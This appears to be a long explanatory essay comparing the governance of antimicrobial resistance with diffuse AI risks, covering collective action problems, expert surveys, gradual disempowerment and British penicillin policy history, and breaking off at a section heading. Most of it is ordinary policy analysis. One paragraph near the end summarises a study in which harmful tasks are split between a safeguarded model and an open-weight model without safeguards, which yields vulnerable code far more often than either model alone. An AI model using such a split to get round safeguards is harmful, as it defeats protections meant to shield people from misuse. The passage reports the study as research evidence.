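# What the global response to antimicrobial resistance teaches about governing diffuse AI risks

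## Antimicrobial resistance, diffuse AI risks and how to compare them

Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) is the ability of bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites to survive the drugs meant to kill them. Those drugs include antibiotics, which act on bacteria, as well as antivirals, antifungals and antiparasitics. People use them on themselves, on animals and on crops. When the drugs stop working, ordinary infections become hard or impossible to cure, and surgery becomes riskier. Millions of prescribers, patients, farmers and manufacturers contribute to the problem, and a particular death can almost never be traced to one of them.

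Governments have tried to manage AMR for decades. Some of the harms that people expect from artificial intelligence (AI) are similar in that they would come from the actions of many companies and users, not from one bad decision. The AMR record may therefore provide evidence on how to govern these harms. How much of it applies depends on how alike the two problems are, so the comparison starts with the biology of resistance.

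### How resistance arises

Bacteria can become resistant when a chance error in copying their DNA alters the protein that a drug attacks. They can also acquire resistance genes from one another, often on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between cells and sometimes between species. Many of these genes are far older than medicine. *Antimicrobial resistance at a turning point*, a 2025 review, traces them to environmental bacteria, including soil bacteria that make antibiotics themselves. Some of the genes produce enzymes that destroy the drug. Others make the cell wall harder to penetrate or, as *Antimicrobial Resistance at the Human–Animal–Environment Interface* (2026) describes, produce pumps that push the drug back out.

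Drug use then determines which variants spread. In the best-known account, resistance develops in a patient whose treatment is too weak or too short, and this fits tuberculosis fairly well. Resistance to any one of the main tuberculosis drugs takes only a single mutation, so a patient may already carry a few resistant bacilli before treatment. Poor treatment kills the others and leaves those few to multiply and infect someone else.

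For many other dangerous bacteria this account is misleading, as two epidemiologists, Lipsitch and Samore (2002), in *Antimicrobial Use and Antimicrobial Resistance*, explained. Resistance in the hospital bacterium MRSA, or penicillin resistance in the pneumococcus (a common cause of pneumonia), requires changes too complex to arise in one patient during one course of tablets. The patient has to catch the resistant strain from somebody. Antibiotics help that strain along by less obvious routes:

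- A treatment that works removes the susceptible strain from circulation. Carrying one strain tends to keep others out, so the patient's contacts, who now meet the susceptible strain less often, become more likely to pick up the resistant one.
- Treatment also clears out harmless resident bacteria, which leaves the patient open to whatever is going round the ward.
- In a patient who already carries resistant bacteria, it can kill their competitors, so that they multiply and the patient sheds more of them.

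Someone who has never taken an antibiotic can run a higher risk of resistant infection because other people have taken them. Correct treatment also adds to resistance, and for some bacteria, the more thoroughly a drug works, the more it favours resistant strains. Lipsitch and Samore noted that a course of penicillin-type drugs may raise a patient's own odds of carrying resistant pneumococcus only slightly and briefly, even though all such courses together make resistance more common. A doctor who watched only their own patients could therefore honestly conclude that their prescribing did no harm.

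The last step is spread, as happened with *mcr-1*, a gene that protects bacteria against colistin. Doctors reserve this drug for infections that resist nearly everything else. In 2015 a team in China reported the gene on a plasmid in *E. coli* from pigs, retail meat and hospital patients. Until then specialists had thought that colistin resistance came mostly from mutations that do not pass easily between bacteria. Within a few years researchers had reported *mcr-1* from more than 50 countries, in livestock, pets, wildlife, food, patients, soil, sewage and river water. Some of that spread must have happened before anyone looked for the gene. The 2026 review *mcr‐Mediated Colistin Resistance in Escherichia coli* attributes most of it to farming, because farmers in many countries, especially in Asia, routinely mixed colistin into feed to speed growth and prevent disease. The World Health Organization's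 *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026) lists other channels, including waste from drug factories, hospitals and farms, international travel, and trade in food and live animals.

### What resistance costs

The most thorough estimate of the damage, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024), is that bacterial AMR caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and was associated with 4.71 million. Deaths caused by resistance, called "attributable" deaths, are those that would have been avoided if every resistant infection had instead been an infection with the same bacterium in a form that drugs could still kill. Associated deaths are those that would have been avoided if the resistant infections had not occurred at all.

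Suppose that 500 people catch a resistant infection and 100 of them die, and that 75 would have died had the strain been treatable. All 100 deaths are associated with resistance, and resistance caused 25 of them. These numbers are invented, but the global ratio of associated deaths to caused deaths is also close to four to one. The right figure to use depends on the remedy. The larger number is the better guide to how many lives a vaccine could save, because a vaccine prevents the infection altogether. The smaller number is the better guide for a new antibiotic, which only makes the infection treatable.

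Laxminarayan, Limmathurotsakul and colleagues wrote in a July 2026 *Lancet* article, excerpted by the health-information forum HIFA, that a substantial portion of the 4.71 million deaths reflects patients who never received the correct antibiotic because of misdiagnosis, shortage or price. The total therefore includes deaths from too little access to antibiotics as well as from overuse.

Naghavi and colleagues forecast that AMR will cause 39.1 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, with a plausible range of 33 to 46 million, and be associated with 169 million. They expect yearly deaths caused by AMR to rise by about 70% between 2022 and 2050, mostly because of population growth and ageing. After adjustment for age, they expect the death rate to fall from 14.2 to 12.4 per 100,000 people. Between 1990 and 2019, rising resistance added about 675,000 yearly associated deaths, but lower death rates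 from sepsis (organ failure brought on by infection) had a larger effect, reducing them by about 3.1 million.

Laboratory tests measure resistance more directly. WHO's fact sheet *Antimicrobial resistance* (2026) reports that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 were resistant. The Pan American Health Organization's release *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) puts the share at one in three in WHO's South-East Asian and Eastern Mediterranean regions. Both figures depend on which patients get tested. Large specialist hospitals can skew the sample, and Naghavi and colleagues had to correct for this in their own data.

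Four international organisations, together called the Quadripartite, lead the organised response to AMR: WHO for human health, FAO for food and farming, WOAH for animal health and UNEP for the environment. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, adopted a Global Action Plan in 2015 and a successor for 2026 to 2036 in May 2026, as WHO's *The World Health Assembly adopts updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026) records. The United Nations General Assembly held high-level meetings on AMR in 2016 and 2024, and there is now an Independent Panel on Evidence for Action. Countries write national action plans and rate their own progress each year in a survey called TrACSS. They also send data on resistance and on drug use in people to a WHO system called GLASS, and separate databases cover animals and food. Doctors, hospitals and vets practise stewardship,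 which means limiting antimicrobials to the cases, doses and durations that need them, and some governments forbid farmers to use the drugs to make animals grow faster. A trust fund set up in 2019 supports work in individual countries. To get new drugs made, funders offer grants and sometimes "pull incentives", which are payments promised for a successful product.

### Diffuse AI risk

A diffuse AI risk is a possible harm from AI that results from the combined conduct of many actors, none of whom causes it alone. More familiar AI harms, such as accidents and misuse, can be traced to a particular person or organization. In a 2024 article on AI and large-scale societal harm, the legal scholar Noam Kolt gave an example of an accident: an AI system with the goal of saving energy at water-treatment plants might cut off their power. The developer that trained the system, or the deployer that put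 it to use, could answer for that and repair it. In a case of misuse, such as someone using a drug-discovery tool to design chemical weapons, the police can look for the person responsible.

With diffuse harms, nobody is in that position. Kolt argued that they arise from the interaction of complex systems, including company structures and regulation, and that the organisations building AI "do not bear the costs of diffuse societal harms". A small early case came from Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions. It banned answers written with the chatbot ChatGPT because they looked reliable, were often wrong and were too numerous to check. The next reader can correct a single wrong answer, but the volume of them caused damage, even though most of the people posting presumably thought they were helping.

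No sharp line separates diffuse risks from accidents and misuse, but as a rough test, a risk is diffuse if removing any one actor would leave the harm at about the same size. This test resembles the counterfactuals used to estimate deaths from AMR. Three cases illustrate the range of diffuse risks.

One is mass use, such as reliance on chatbots for company and advice. No single conversation need hurt anyone, and many probably do some good. The worry is what happens to friendships, or to the habit of consulting other people, when a large part of the population does this every day. Kolt cited research in which more powerful models were more likely to give answers that reinforced a user's own preferences. That hardly matters in one chat, but ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, so even a tiny effect on each person could add up. Of the three cases,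 this is the closest to ordinary prescribing, where the individual act is usually defensible.

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Public repositories such as Hugging Face offer both original models and versions that users have modified, including some with the safety training removed. The developer cannot recall a downloaded copy or force a correction onto it, just as nobody could recall the resistance gene *mcr-1* once it was on a mobile plasmid. A person who commits a crime with such a model is clearly misusing it, but the model's availability has diffuse causes, because the developer, the people who altered it and the sites that host it all contributed.

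The remaining case is AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In February 2025, when groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) already pointed to some that traded million-dollar assets and some that recommended actions to commanders in battle. Errors that are tolerable in one agent may compound as agents pass work to each other. Agents may also fail all at once because they share a flaw, a real prospect when one trained model can run as millions of instances. The paper treats legal liability for harms that no single system causes as an open problem. The shared flaw is the least diffuse of these risks, though. If every copy runs on one company's servers, that company can fix them all, and the risk looks more like a very large accident.

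### Four questions, and what an analogy can show

Comparisons between fields go wrong when each mechanism gets its own yardstick, so it helps to ask the same things of all of them.

Governance measures differ in whom they bind. An antimicrobial resistance plan that commits a health ministry does not commit a farmer buying feed. In AI, the parties a rule could bind range from a small number of leading developers, through many more deployers, to the people who alter open-weight models and the general public. A rule needs a point of control, a stage where the actors are few and visible enough for somebody to enforce it.

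Officials dealing with AMR can measure drugs sold, the resistant share of infections, or deaths, and these can move in opposite directions. Among children under five, deaths from AMR fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, while resistant bacteria played a part in a growing share of the remaining sepsis deaths. Reliance on chatbots has no obvious equivalent of a laboratory test for resistance.

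A governance response should be judged partly by how fast it acts compared with the problem it is meant to slow. A resistance gene carried on a plasmid was found across the world within a few years, and a chatbot reached 100 million users in two months. Warnings about antimicrobial resistance are nearly as old as penicillin, so early knowledge has not guaranteed an early response.

A doctor who withholds an antibiotic takes a small risk with their patient's health to benefit strangers. This is the core of the collective action problem, in which everyone ends up worse off when each actor does what is best for itself. Someone also has to fund the laboratories and the new drugs. Kolt argues that the diffuse harms AI companies cause fall on other people.

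An analogy of this kind is better for explaining failures than for predicting successes. If a rule on antibiotics failed because nobody could see what farmers were buying, an AI rule that relies on seeing what people do with downloaded models has the same weakness, and its supporters need to explain how they would get around it. A success transfers less readily because it may have depended on something AI lacks, such as licensed prescribers who control access. The results of AMR policies are also hard to judge, because population change, ageing and better care have affected deaths so much that a fall in deaths is, by itself, weak evidence that a country's policy worked.

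The comparison also cannot show how likely or how large the AI harms are. Naghavi and colleagues worked from 520 million records of infections and deaths, and no comparable data exist for most diffuse AI risks. The problems themselves differ too. Antibiotics become less effective as people use them, whereas AI models do not wear out, though the skills or trust of the people around them might. Companies, unlike bacteria, respond to incentives and can redesign their products. Rules that keep antibiotics from patients who need them kill some of those patients, while few restrictions on a chatbot would do such direct harm.

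## Why no single actor is responsible

The philosopher Schwenkenbecher (2017), in *Who is responsible for anti-microbial resistance?*, separates three questions about responsibility for AMR: who caused the problem, who deserves blame for it, and who ought to fix it. The answers can differ. Someone who buys a contaminated factory site, for example, may have to clean it up without having caused the contamination or deserving blame for it. In AMR, each question has so many answers that no single answer does much to settle who is responsible.

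Every course of antibiotics adds a little to resistance, and so does every hospital ward or farm where a resistant strain spreads. If any one prescriber stopped, the overall level of resistance would barely change.

Blame is even harder to assign because correct treatment also adds to resistance. A doctor who gives a child penicillin for pneumonia has done nothing wrong. Some prescribing is at fault, but that fault is spread across many prescribers. *Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems* (Weldon, Liddell and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that about 43% of antibiotic prescriptions at outpatient visits in the United States in 2015 were inappropriate or had no documented reason.

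No one could solve the problem alone, and each party can say that it did not cause the problem and so need not help. Schwenkenbecher pointed out that this excuse assumes that people only have to fix what they broke, and that they broke something only if their own act made a difference. The factory site counts against the first assumption. Against the second, Schwenkenbecher cited Derek Parfit, who argued that moral thinking must include acts that do harm only in combination with many similar ones. On this view, people share a duty to fix a problem if they could fix or improve it together, and each person should contribute. Patients, doctors and farmers therefore owe it to others to use fewer antibiotics only if using fewer would in fact help.

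### A hundred users

Individually reasonable choices can leave everyone worse off. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who share a drug, each use benefits the person taking it by 5 but makes the drug less effective, which harms each of the 100, including the taker, by 0.1. Taking the drug therefore leaves a person 4.9 better off, whatever the others do. But if all 100 take it, each gains 5 and loses 100 × 0.1 = 10, ending up 5 worse off than if nobody had taken it.

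More generally, if *k* people take the drug, each of them ends with 5 − 0.1*k* and everyone else with −0.1*k*. Until *k* reaches 50, the takers are still better off than if nobody had started, so the people causing the problem are the last to be harmed by it. One person's restraint does little good. If one of 100 takers stops, that person's outcome falls from −5 to −9.9, and each of the others gains 0.1.

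The total harm also depends on the size of the group. Among 40 people, one use does 4 units of harm, less than its 5 units of benefit, but among 100 people it does 10. Schwenkenbecher made the similar point that many moral concepts probably developed in small communities, where an act affected only a few people nearby.

Banning the drug would not be the best outcome either. Suppose 20 of the 100 have a dangerous infection and the drug is worth 50 to each of them. Each of those uses does a total harm of 10, so they should go ahead. The aim of stewardship, in these terms, is to stop the uses worth less than 10 and allow the rest.

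Now suppose one supplier sets the default for all 100 people, and they leave the setting alone. Turning the use off by default moves the group's total from −500 to 0, and the supplier is clearly responsible for any harm and for fixing it. But if the supplier earns 1 per use and bears none of the loss, it makes 100 by leaving the use on, and only a charge of more than 1 per use would make turning it off the better choice. Each user would also still gain 4.9 by turning the use back on or by moving to a rival that leaves it on. So the default protects the group only while switching is troublesome and rivals have to follow the same rule.

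### Nine problems instead of one

The 100-user case is a commons dilemma, or "tragedy of the commons", and much writing on AMR has relied on that description. Baekkeskov, Rubin and colleagues (2020), in *Antimicrobial Resistance as a Global Health Crisis*, used it because the benefits of antimicrobials are local and the harms of resistance are global, though they also mentioned free riding and conflicting interests. Weldon and colleagues think the label fits one part of AMR and hides the others. Building on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources, they found at least nine distinct collective action problems.

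They began with the kind of good at stake. A pill is a private good, since only one person can swallow it. The effectiveness of antibiotics is a common-pool resource, something that is hard to keep anyone from using and that each use depletes. Shared data on resistance would be a public good, because one country's use of it takes nothing from another. They then asked whether the trouble lies in using the good up or in supplying it, and what each party gains or loses by cooperating. Their two-player examples give "you" these pay-offs:

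| Problem | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Weakest-link problem | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In the commons dilemma, each player gets a higher payoff by refusing to cooperate, whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or refuses (1 instead of 0). Both therefore refuse and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Talking does not help unless something changes the payoffs, such as an enforceable limit on use, or gives each player reason to trust the other.

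In a volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to provide a good for everyone. Each player would rather someone else volunteered, but would rather volunteer than go without. Developing a new antibiotic fits this description if one or a few countries could fund it for everyone. The risk that nobody volunteers rises as the group grows. If the good is worth 5 to each player and volunteering costs 1, a volunteer is certain to gain 4. With two players, waiting has the same expected value if the other player volunteers with a probability of 80%. If both volunteer with that probability, the chance that neither does is 4%. With 100 players, the same reasoning gives each one less than a 2% chance of volunteering, and the chance that nobody does rises to almost 20%.

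In a weakest-link problem, the shared result depends on whoever contributes least. No country gains by letting down partners who make an effort, so cooperation fails because countries doubt each other or because one of them lacks the means. If a country would gain as much from matched effort as it would lose from unmatched effort, high effort is worth the risk only when the others are more likely than not to match it. A country that is 90% sure of each of ten others has only about a 35% chance that all ten will come through, if their efforts are independent, so it should not make the effort. The remedy is to help the countries that lag behind, because beyond some point a rich country protects itself better by spending on infection control abroad than by spending more at home.

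In a stag hunt, players can win a large prize by working together or a small, safe one by going alone. Weldon and colleagues apply this game to surveillance methods. If every country could change its methods for free, any common standard would do. They call this case "pure coordination", in which both players get 5 if they pick the same option and 0 if they do not. When some countries have to pay to change their laboratory practice, they have a reason to keep their current methods, and the problem becomes a stag hunt.

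The paper also has a pay-off table for the free-rider problem, which is not usable as printed. One cell seems to have its numbers reversed, so that the free rider loses 3 and the contributor loses nothing. Swapping them does not rescue the example. Two free riders would then get 0 each and two contributors −2 each, so there would be no reason to want contributions at all. The pay-offs seem to omit the benefit that contributing is supposed to bring. None of the nine problems depends on this table:

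| What the world has too little of | Type of problem | Why actors hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restraint in using antimicrobials | Commons dilemma | Each can live off the restraint of others |
| 2. New antimicrobials | Volunteer's dilemma | Each waits for someone else to pay |
| 3. Access to antimicrobials everywhere | Weakest link | Some countries lack the means or have more urgent needs |
| 4. Capacity for surveillance everywhere | Weakest link | Rich countries underrate the benefit of paying for it elsewhere |
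| 5. Common surveillance methods, if switching is free | Pure coordination | Nobody has settled which standard to use |
| 6. Common surveillance methods, if switching is costly | Stag hunt | Those who must change bear the cost |
| 7. Access to diagnostic tests and alternative treatments | Weakest link | Some countries lack the means |
| 8. New surveillance tools, tests and alternative treatments | Volunteer's dilemma | Each waits for someone else to pay, and sales are uncertain |
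| 9. Infection prevention everywhere | Weakest link | Some countries lack the money |

Numbers 5 and 6 are the same issue under two assumptions, so a stricter count would give eight. The mix of problems matters more than the total. Only one entry is a commons dilemma, and four are weakest-link problems, which call for helping the poorest participants rather than restricting everyone.

Solving one of these problems can also make another worse. Saving new antibiotics for emergencies keeps them effective for longer but reduces the sales that would fund the next one, and expanding access carelessly makes them lose effectiveness faster. Even when solving one problem does no harm, it doesn't guarantee progress on the next. In the COVID-19 pandemic, a few governments and companies paid to develop vaccines, which solved a volunteer's dilemma, but rich countries then took most of the doses.

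Weldon and colleagues assigned the types by argument, without measuring any of these pay-offs. They also concede that models of self-interested calculation leave out culture and social norms. Even so, their list shows that more restraint in prescribing could solve only part of the problem.

### Drug use explains only part of resistance

Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. Collignon, Beggs and colleagues (2018), in *Anthropological and socioeconomic factors contributing to global antimicrobial resistance*, compared resistance in 103 countries with income, education, climate, health spending, infrastructure and quality of government. For 73 countries they also had figures on antibiotic consumption. Before they adjusted for the other factors, higher consumption was associated with lower resistance, probably because richer countries buy more drugs and also have better sanitation.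 After adjusting, they found no statistically significant link between consumption and resistance, either in *E. coli* (p = 0.64) or in a combined measure covering several bacteria (p = 0.070).

Countries with better infrastructure, measured by an index that included sanitation, clean water and electricity, tended to have lower resistance, both in *E. coli* and on a combined measure. So did countries with better government, judged by corruption, political stability and the rule of law. The models accounted for 54% of the variation between countries in *E. coli* resistance and 75% in the combined measure.

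Collignon and colleagues concluded that contagion, the spread of resistant strains and genes, matters more than the amount of drugs used. This fits Lipsitch and Samore's point that many patients catch a resistant strain from someone else. In *Socioeconomic Enablers for Contagion*, Collignon and Beggs (2019) grouped countries into regions and also found that the regions that used more antibiotics had less resistance.

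This doesn't prove that building sewers would lower resistance. Countries with good sewers differ from others in many ways, and no statistical model captures all of them. The consumption figures came from a single year, while resistance may reflect decades of earlier use. With only 73 countries, a real effect of consumption could also fail to reach statistical significance.

Later work makes it hard to dismiss the role of antibiotic consumption. Maugeri, Barchitta and colleagues (2023), in *Socio-economic, governance and health indicators shaping antimicrobial resistance*, studied 30 European countries and found that higher consumption was associated with more resistance, even after adjusting for differences in governance, health, wealth and population. They also estimated that lower consumption accounted for 31.5% of the link between better governance and lower resistance. That estimate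 is uncertain, with a plausible range from almost nothing to roughly two-thirds, and the study counted only antibiotics taken outside hospitals.

One Health Trust (2023), a research organisation, reported on another international study, which found links in both directions between people and livestock. Higher antimicrobial use in people was associated with more resistance both in the bacteria that most concern WHO and in farm animals. Higher use in animals was associated with more resistance in some of the most dangerous human infections.

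Most likely, drug use creates and favours resistant bacteria, while water, housing, hospitals and honest administration affect how far they spread. If so, Schwenkenbecher's condition holds, since using fewer drugs would help, but more people share the duty, including finance ministers and water engineers who do not prescribe drugs. In AI, too, the conditions that let small harms spread may matter as much as the amount of use.

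### Which problems the AI cases resemble

The three AI cases from the first section are different kinds of problem. Mass use is a commons dilemma only to the extent that it harms other people. The flood of AI-generated answers on Stack Overflow fits well, because each person who posted one gained a little while every reader lost some of the trust that made the forum worth consulting. Companionship is a less clear case. If someone who talks to a chatbot every evening grows lonelier, most of the harm falls on that person, and the problem is closer to consumer protection. It becomes a collective action problem if their friends also lose company and turn to chatbots themselves.

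Open-weight models come closest to a weakest-link problem. If one developer releases a capable model whose safeguards users can remove, other developers' caution does not protect anyone from that model. But in the AMR cases, the weakest link is usually a poor country that lacks the means to do more. A company that releases an open-weight model has the means, and it may gain customers or influence by doing so even if every rival holds back. That incentive is typical of a commons dilemma, and the kind of aid that helps a country build laboratories would not remove it. Open release also benefits people who could not otherwise afford or inspect such models, so many would object to calling it a low level of effort.

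Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build at least some of the protocols through which AI agents communicate, because those protocols make the agents more useful and bring in revenue. But they expect companies to supply too few tools for monitoring agents and reporting incidents. This looks like a volunteer's dilemma, because everyone would benefit from these tools and each company can wait for another to pay for them.

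Existing law does not settle who is responsible for the harm. Hammond and colleagues note that if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, possibly neither is liable for what a single AI agent did. When several agents contribute, a court would also have to divide the responsibility. Joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full amount from any one of the parties at fault, could help with the division but not with deciding whether anyone was at fault.

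Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call the spread of responsibility across several companies the "many-hands problem". The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to the company that supplies a general-purpose model, the company that builds a system on it and the deployer. It assumes that the later companies can manage the risks using information the earlier ones disclose. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt this, because the information may be late or too coarse and the later companies may lack the technical means to monitor or override an agent. Third-party suppliers of the tools that agents use mostly fall outside the Act's main categories, even though those tools shape what the agents can do.

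### Harms that accumulate

In these cases someone could at least point to a harmful act or product. Some researchers worry about a slower process whose separate steps look harmless or even beneficial. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished "decisive" from "accumulative" risks to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a very capable AI system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, insecurity and loss of trust, which weaken societies until a shock they would once have survived brings them down.

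*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over society without any AI system rebelling or anyone intending it. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs human authors and audiences. If AI takes over more and more of these roles, each time because it is cheaper or better, workers lose the power to strike, and governments that can raise revenue and keep order without much of the population have less reason to listen to it. These losses reinforce each other, since those who gain economic power can use it to influence laws and opinion.

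A company deciding whether to automate faces the same incentives as a user in the 100-user example. If it automates, it keeps the savings and bears a tiny part of the effect on society, while refusing means losing ground to its competitors. The evidence is weaker than for AMR, because resistance is a measured process with a known mechanism, while gradual disempowerment is a forecast. Much of that forecast depends on how far people's political rights rest on their economic usefulness. Someone who thinks elections, courts and constitutions can still hold governments to account when AI does most of the work will expect people to keep control.

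### Where experts place responsibility

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI specialists from 37 countries about responsibility for AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. Between September and November 2025, 214 of the experts completed all three rounds. The experts considered 24 risks and rated seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5, first for vulnerability and then for responsibility.

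Users and affected members of the public scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability on almost every risk, but the affected public mostly scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did so on most of them. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation and medicines have a similar split, with passengers and patients exposed and manufacturers and regulators in charge. Those industries also have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to connect the two groups, but such arrangements are new or missing for AI.

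The experts also gave deployers a moderate to high share of responsibility. According to Saeri and colleagues, spreading responsibility this way could add layers of protection, so that one actor catches what another misses, or it could create an "accountability sink", in which everyone shares the responsibility and no one acts on it. They conclude that developers and governments should keep the primary responsibility and that other actors should add to their efforts. They also warn that developers and governments could fail together, because competitive pressure gives developers a motive to press governments for weaker rules.

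Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single score. These need separate ratings, because a 5 for governments could mean that they ought to act, that they are able to, or that they contributed to the harm. The definition did not include blame. The panel was also selective, as some members had nominated themselves and 79% came from Europe or North America.

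The exercise may also have underrated slow harms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their severity scale, with its thresholds for deaths and financial losses, may suit security threats better than gradual social change. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when the experts named the risks that most concerned them, but twentieth when they rated severity.

### Are a few developers responsible after all?

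The experts' emphasis on developers supports an objection to comparing AI with antimicrobial resistance. Millions of people prescribe, sell and take antibiotics, but only a few companies train the most capable AI models. Each of those companies is like the supplier who sets the default for all 100 users. One member of the Delphi panel compared AI developers with social media companies: individuals share the false stories, but "the platforms should bear the brunt of our concern". Changing one model can also reduce several risks at once, since the same model may help with fraud, hacking and propaganda.

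Antibiotics have manufacturers too, but those manufacturers have less control over their products than a developer that runs an AI model on its own servers. No manufacturer can make an antibiotic that kills bacteria without favouring the ones that survive it, or alter a tablet after selling it. The developer can change how its model responds to lonely or gullible users, and the change reaches all of them at once, which makes this a better point of control than any in AMR. A volunteer's dilemma is also easier to solve when there are few actors, as calculated above.

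The few AI developers do not solve the commons dilemma, because they compete. Saeri and colleagues note that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost itself, while society at large receives the benefit. In the 100-user example, the rival supplier who leaves the harmful setting on avoids that cost.

Open-weight models weaken the objection further, by an amount that depends on the harm. Suppose the careful supplier serves 60 of the 100 users and the other 40 run an open version with the harmful setting on. The total loss is 200, compared with 500 if everyone had the setting on. Control over most of the market therefore prevents most of the damage when harm grows in proportion to use, as with low-quality answers on a forum. But if a single capable user can cause the harm, those 40 may be enough for it to happen anyway.

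People can also use open models to get around the safeguards on closed ones. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Jones and colleagues split harmful tasks between a strong model with strict safeguards and a weaker open-weight model without them. The strong model did the difficult but harmless-looking parts, and the weak one did the rest. When asked for vulnerable computer code, each model alone produced it less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Both models are now old, but the method does not depend on their age. Neither developer could have prevented the result by monitoring only its own model.

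Deployers and smaller companies also affect the risk, because they choose the tools, permissions and customers, and a model that is safe in one setting may do harm in another. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise California's and New York's frontier AI laws because the laws put their main duties on large developers and may miss capable agents that smaller organisations build or deploy.

So the objection succeeds for harms that come from how a hosted model treats its users. The developer can often find and fix the cause of these harms, and here AI is less diffuse than AMR. The objection is much weaker for harms that come from how widely people use AI and for what. A developer can make a model honest, careful and hard to misuse, and a company can still replace its staff with it. Better behaviour by the model might even speed up the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because more companies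 would trust it with the work.

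## The delay between warning and action

If no single doctor, farmer or company has enough reason to stop a diffuse harm, governments have to act. Britain's record with antibiotics shows how long they can take, even after an early warning.

### Early control, 1942 to 1947

Doctors knew about drug resistance before they had penicillin. *An Awkward Fit*, by the medical historians Kirchhelle and Podolsky (2022), dates the first clinical reports to 1907, in patients taking arsenic compounds. During early clinical trials of penicillin in 1942, researchers saw resistant infections with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections, according to Stewart's (2023) case study for the research group AI Impacts, *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*.

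Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, ended his December 1945 Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, with a warning about resistance (Fleming, 1945). He imagined a Mr X who buys the drug in a shop and takes too little of it for a sore throat. His streptococci become resistant and infect his wife, who dies of pneumonia because penicillin no longer works. Fleming held Mr X responsible and drew the moral "If you use penicillin, use enough."

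Fleming was right that resistance would spread, but his story left out that correct treatment also favours resistant strains. Its only culprit was a careless person, which suggested that keeping penicillin away from careless people would be enough. Fleming was also hopeful about the supply of drugs, since he expected chemists to improve penicillin and noted that many other antibacterial substances had yet to be investigated.

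Britain acted within two years, partly because it already had controls in place. The government had restricted penicillin under wartime regulations because it was scarce, and when the shortage ended it had to either drop the controls or find a new reason for them. Aneurin Bevan, the Minister of Health, told Parliament that four experts, including Fleming, unanimously expected grave danger from unrestricted sale (Hansard, 1947). Bevan did not want penicillin to become "the plaything of quacks" who would put it in lipstick and face powder. The Penicillin Act of 1947 allowed the public to get it only through a doctor or a vet.

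The objections were about principle and evidence. Sir John Mellor, a Member of Parliament (MP), said it was a novel step to control a medicine that was neither a poison nor a dangerous drug. He thought medical opinion was unsettled and wanted the Act to expire after five years. Another MP had told the Commons that February that nobody yet knew definitely whether indiscriminate use built up resistance (Hansard, 1947). But the MP whose constituency contained the main penicillin factory welcomed the bill and wished it went further.

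Bevan also described resistance mainly as a danger to the user, saying that someone who took small amounts of penicillin for years would get no benefit from it when they needed an operation. Parliament therefore did not have to ask people to go without a drug to protect strangers.

### Penicillin for pigs, 1953

In 1949 scientists at Lederle, an American drug company, found that small, regular doses of antibiotics made farm animals grow faster. The United States licensed antibiotic feed in 1951, and Britain followed in 1953.

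Kirchhelle (2018), in *Swann Song*, a history based largely on government archives, found that the pressure in Britain came as much from officials as from farmers. The country was short of food and foreign currency, and officials wanted more meat from less imported feed. Lederle offered free supplies of its antibiotic and the help of one of the scientists behind the discovery. The farmers' union asked for caution. Health officials objected that the whole purpose of the 1947 Act was to prevent indiscriminate use. Raphael Braude, an animal nutritionist, answered that doctors and vets could turn to other antibiotics if penicillin stopped working. The Minister of Agriculture privately told the president of the farmers' union that he regarded the change as a medical experiment.

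In the Commons debate in Hansard (1953), the new health minister, Iain Macleod, promised that meat from animals fed penicillin would not harm people who ate it and that nobody could extract the drug from the feed. Barnett Stross, a doctor and MP, then described a danger that neither promise addressed. Pigs that ate penicillin every day could develop resistant bacteria, which might spread to humans. Stross still welcomed the bill, which was expected to save about 5% of the food and 10% of the time needed to fatten a pig. The feed would contain between 2 and 20 parts of antibiotic per million, so whole herds would receive the kind of low dose that Fleming had warned about.

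Braude's confidence in new drugs was reasonable at the time. Companies kept discovering them through the 1950s, and Stewart found that research interest in resistance fell during that decade. Some disagreed, including the British physician Lindsey Batten, whose forgotten 1954 warning the health news site STAT recalled in 2016. By the late 1960s discovery was slowing, and more than 80% of *S. aureus* infections, both in and outside hospitals, were resistant to penicillin. Confidence in new drugs had been justified for about twenty years, long enough for farms to come to depend on antibiotics.

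### Sixteen years to the Swann report

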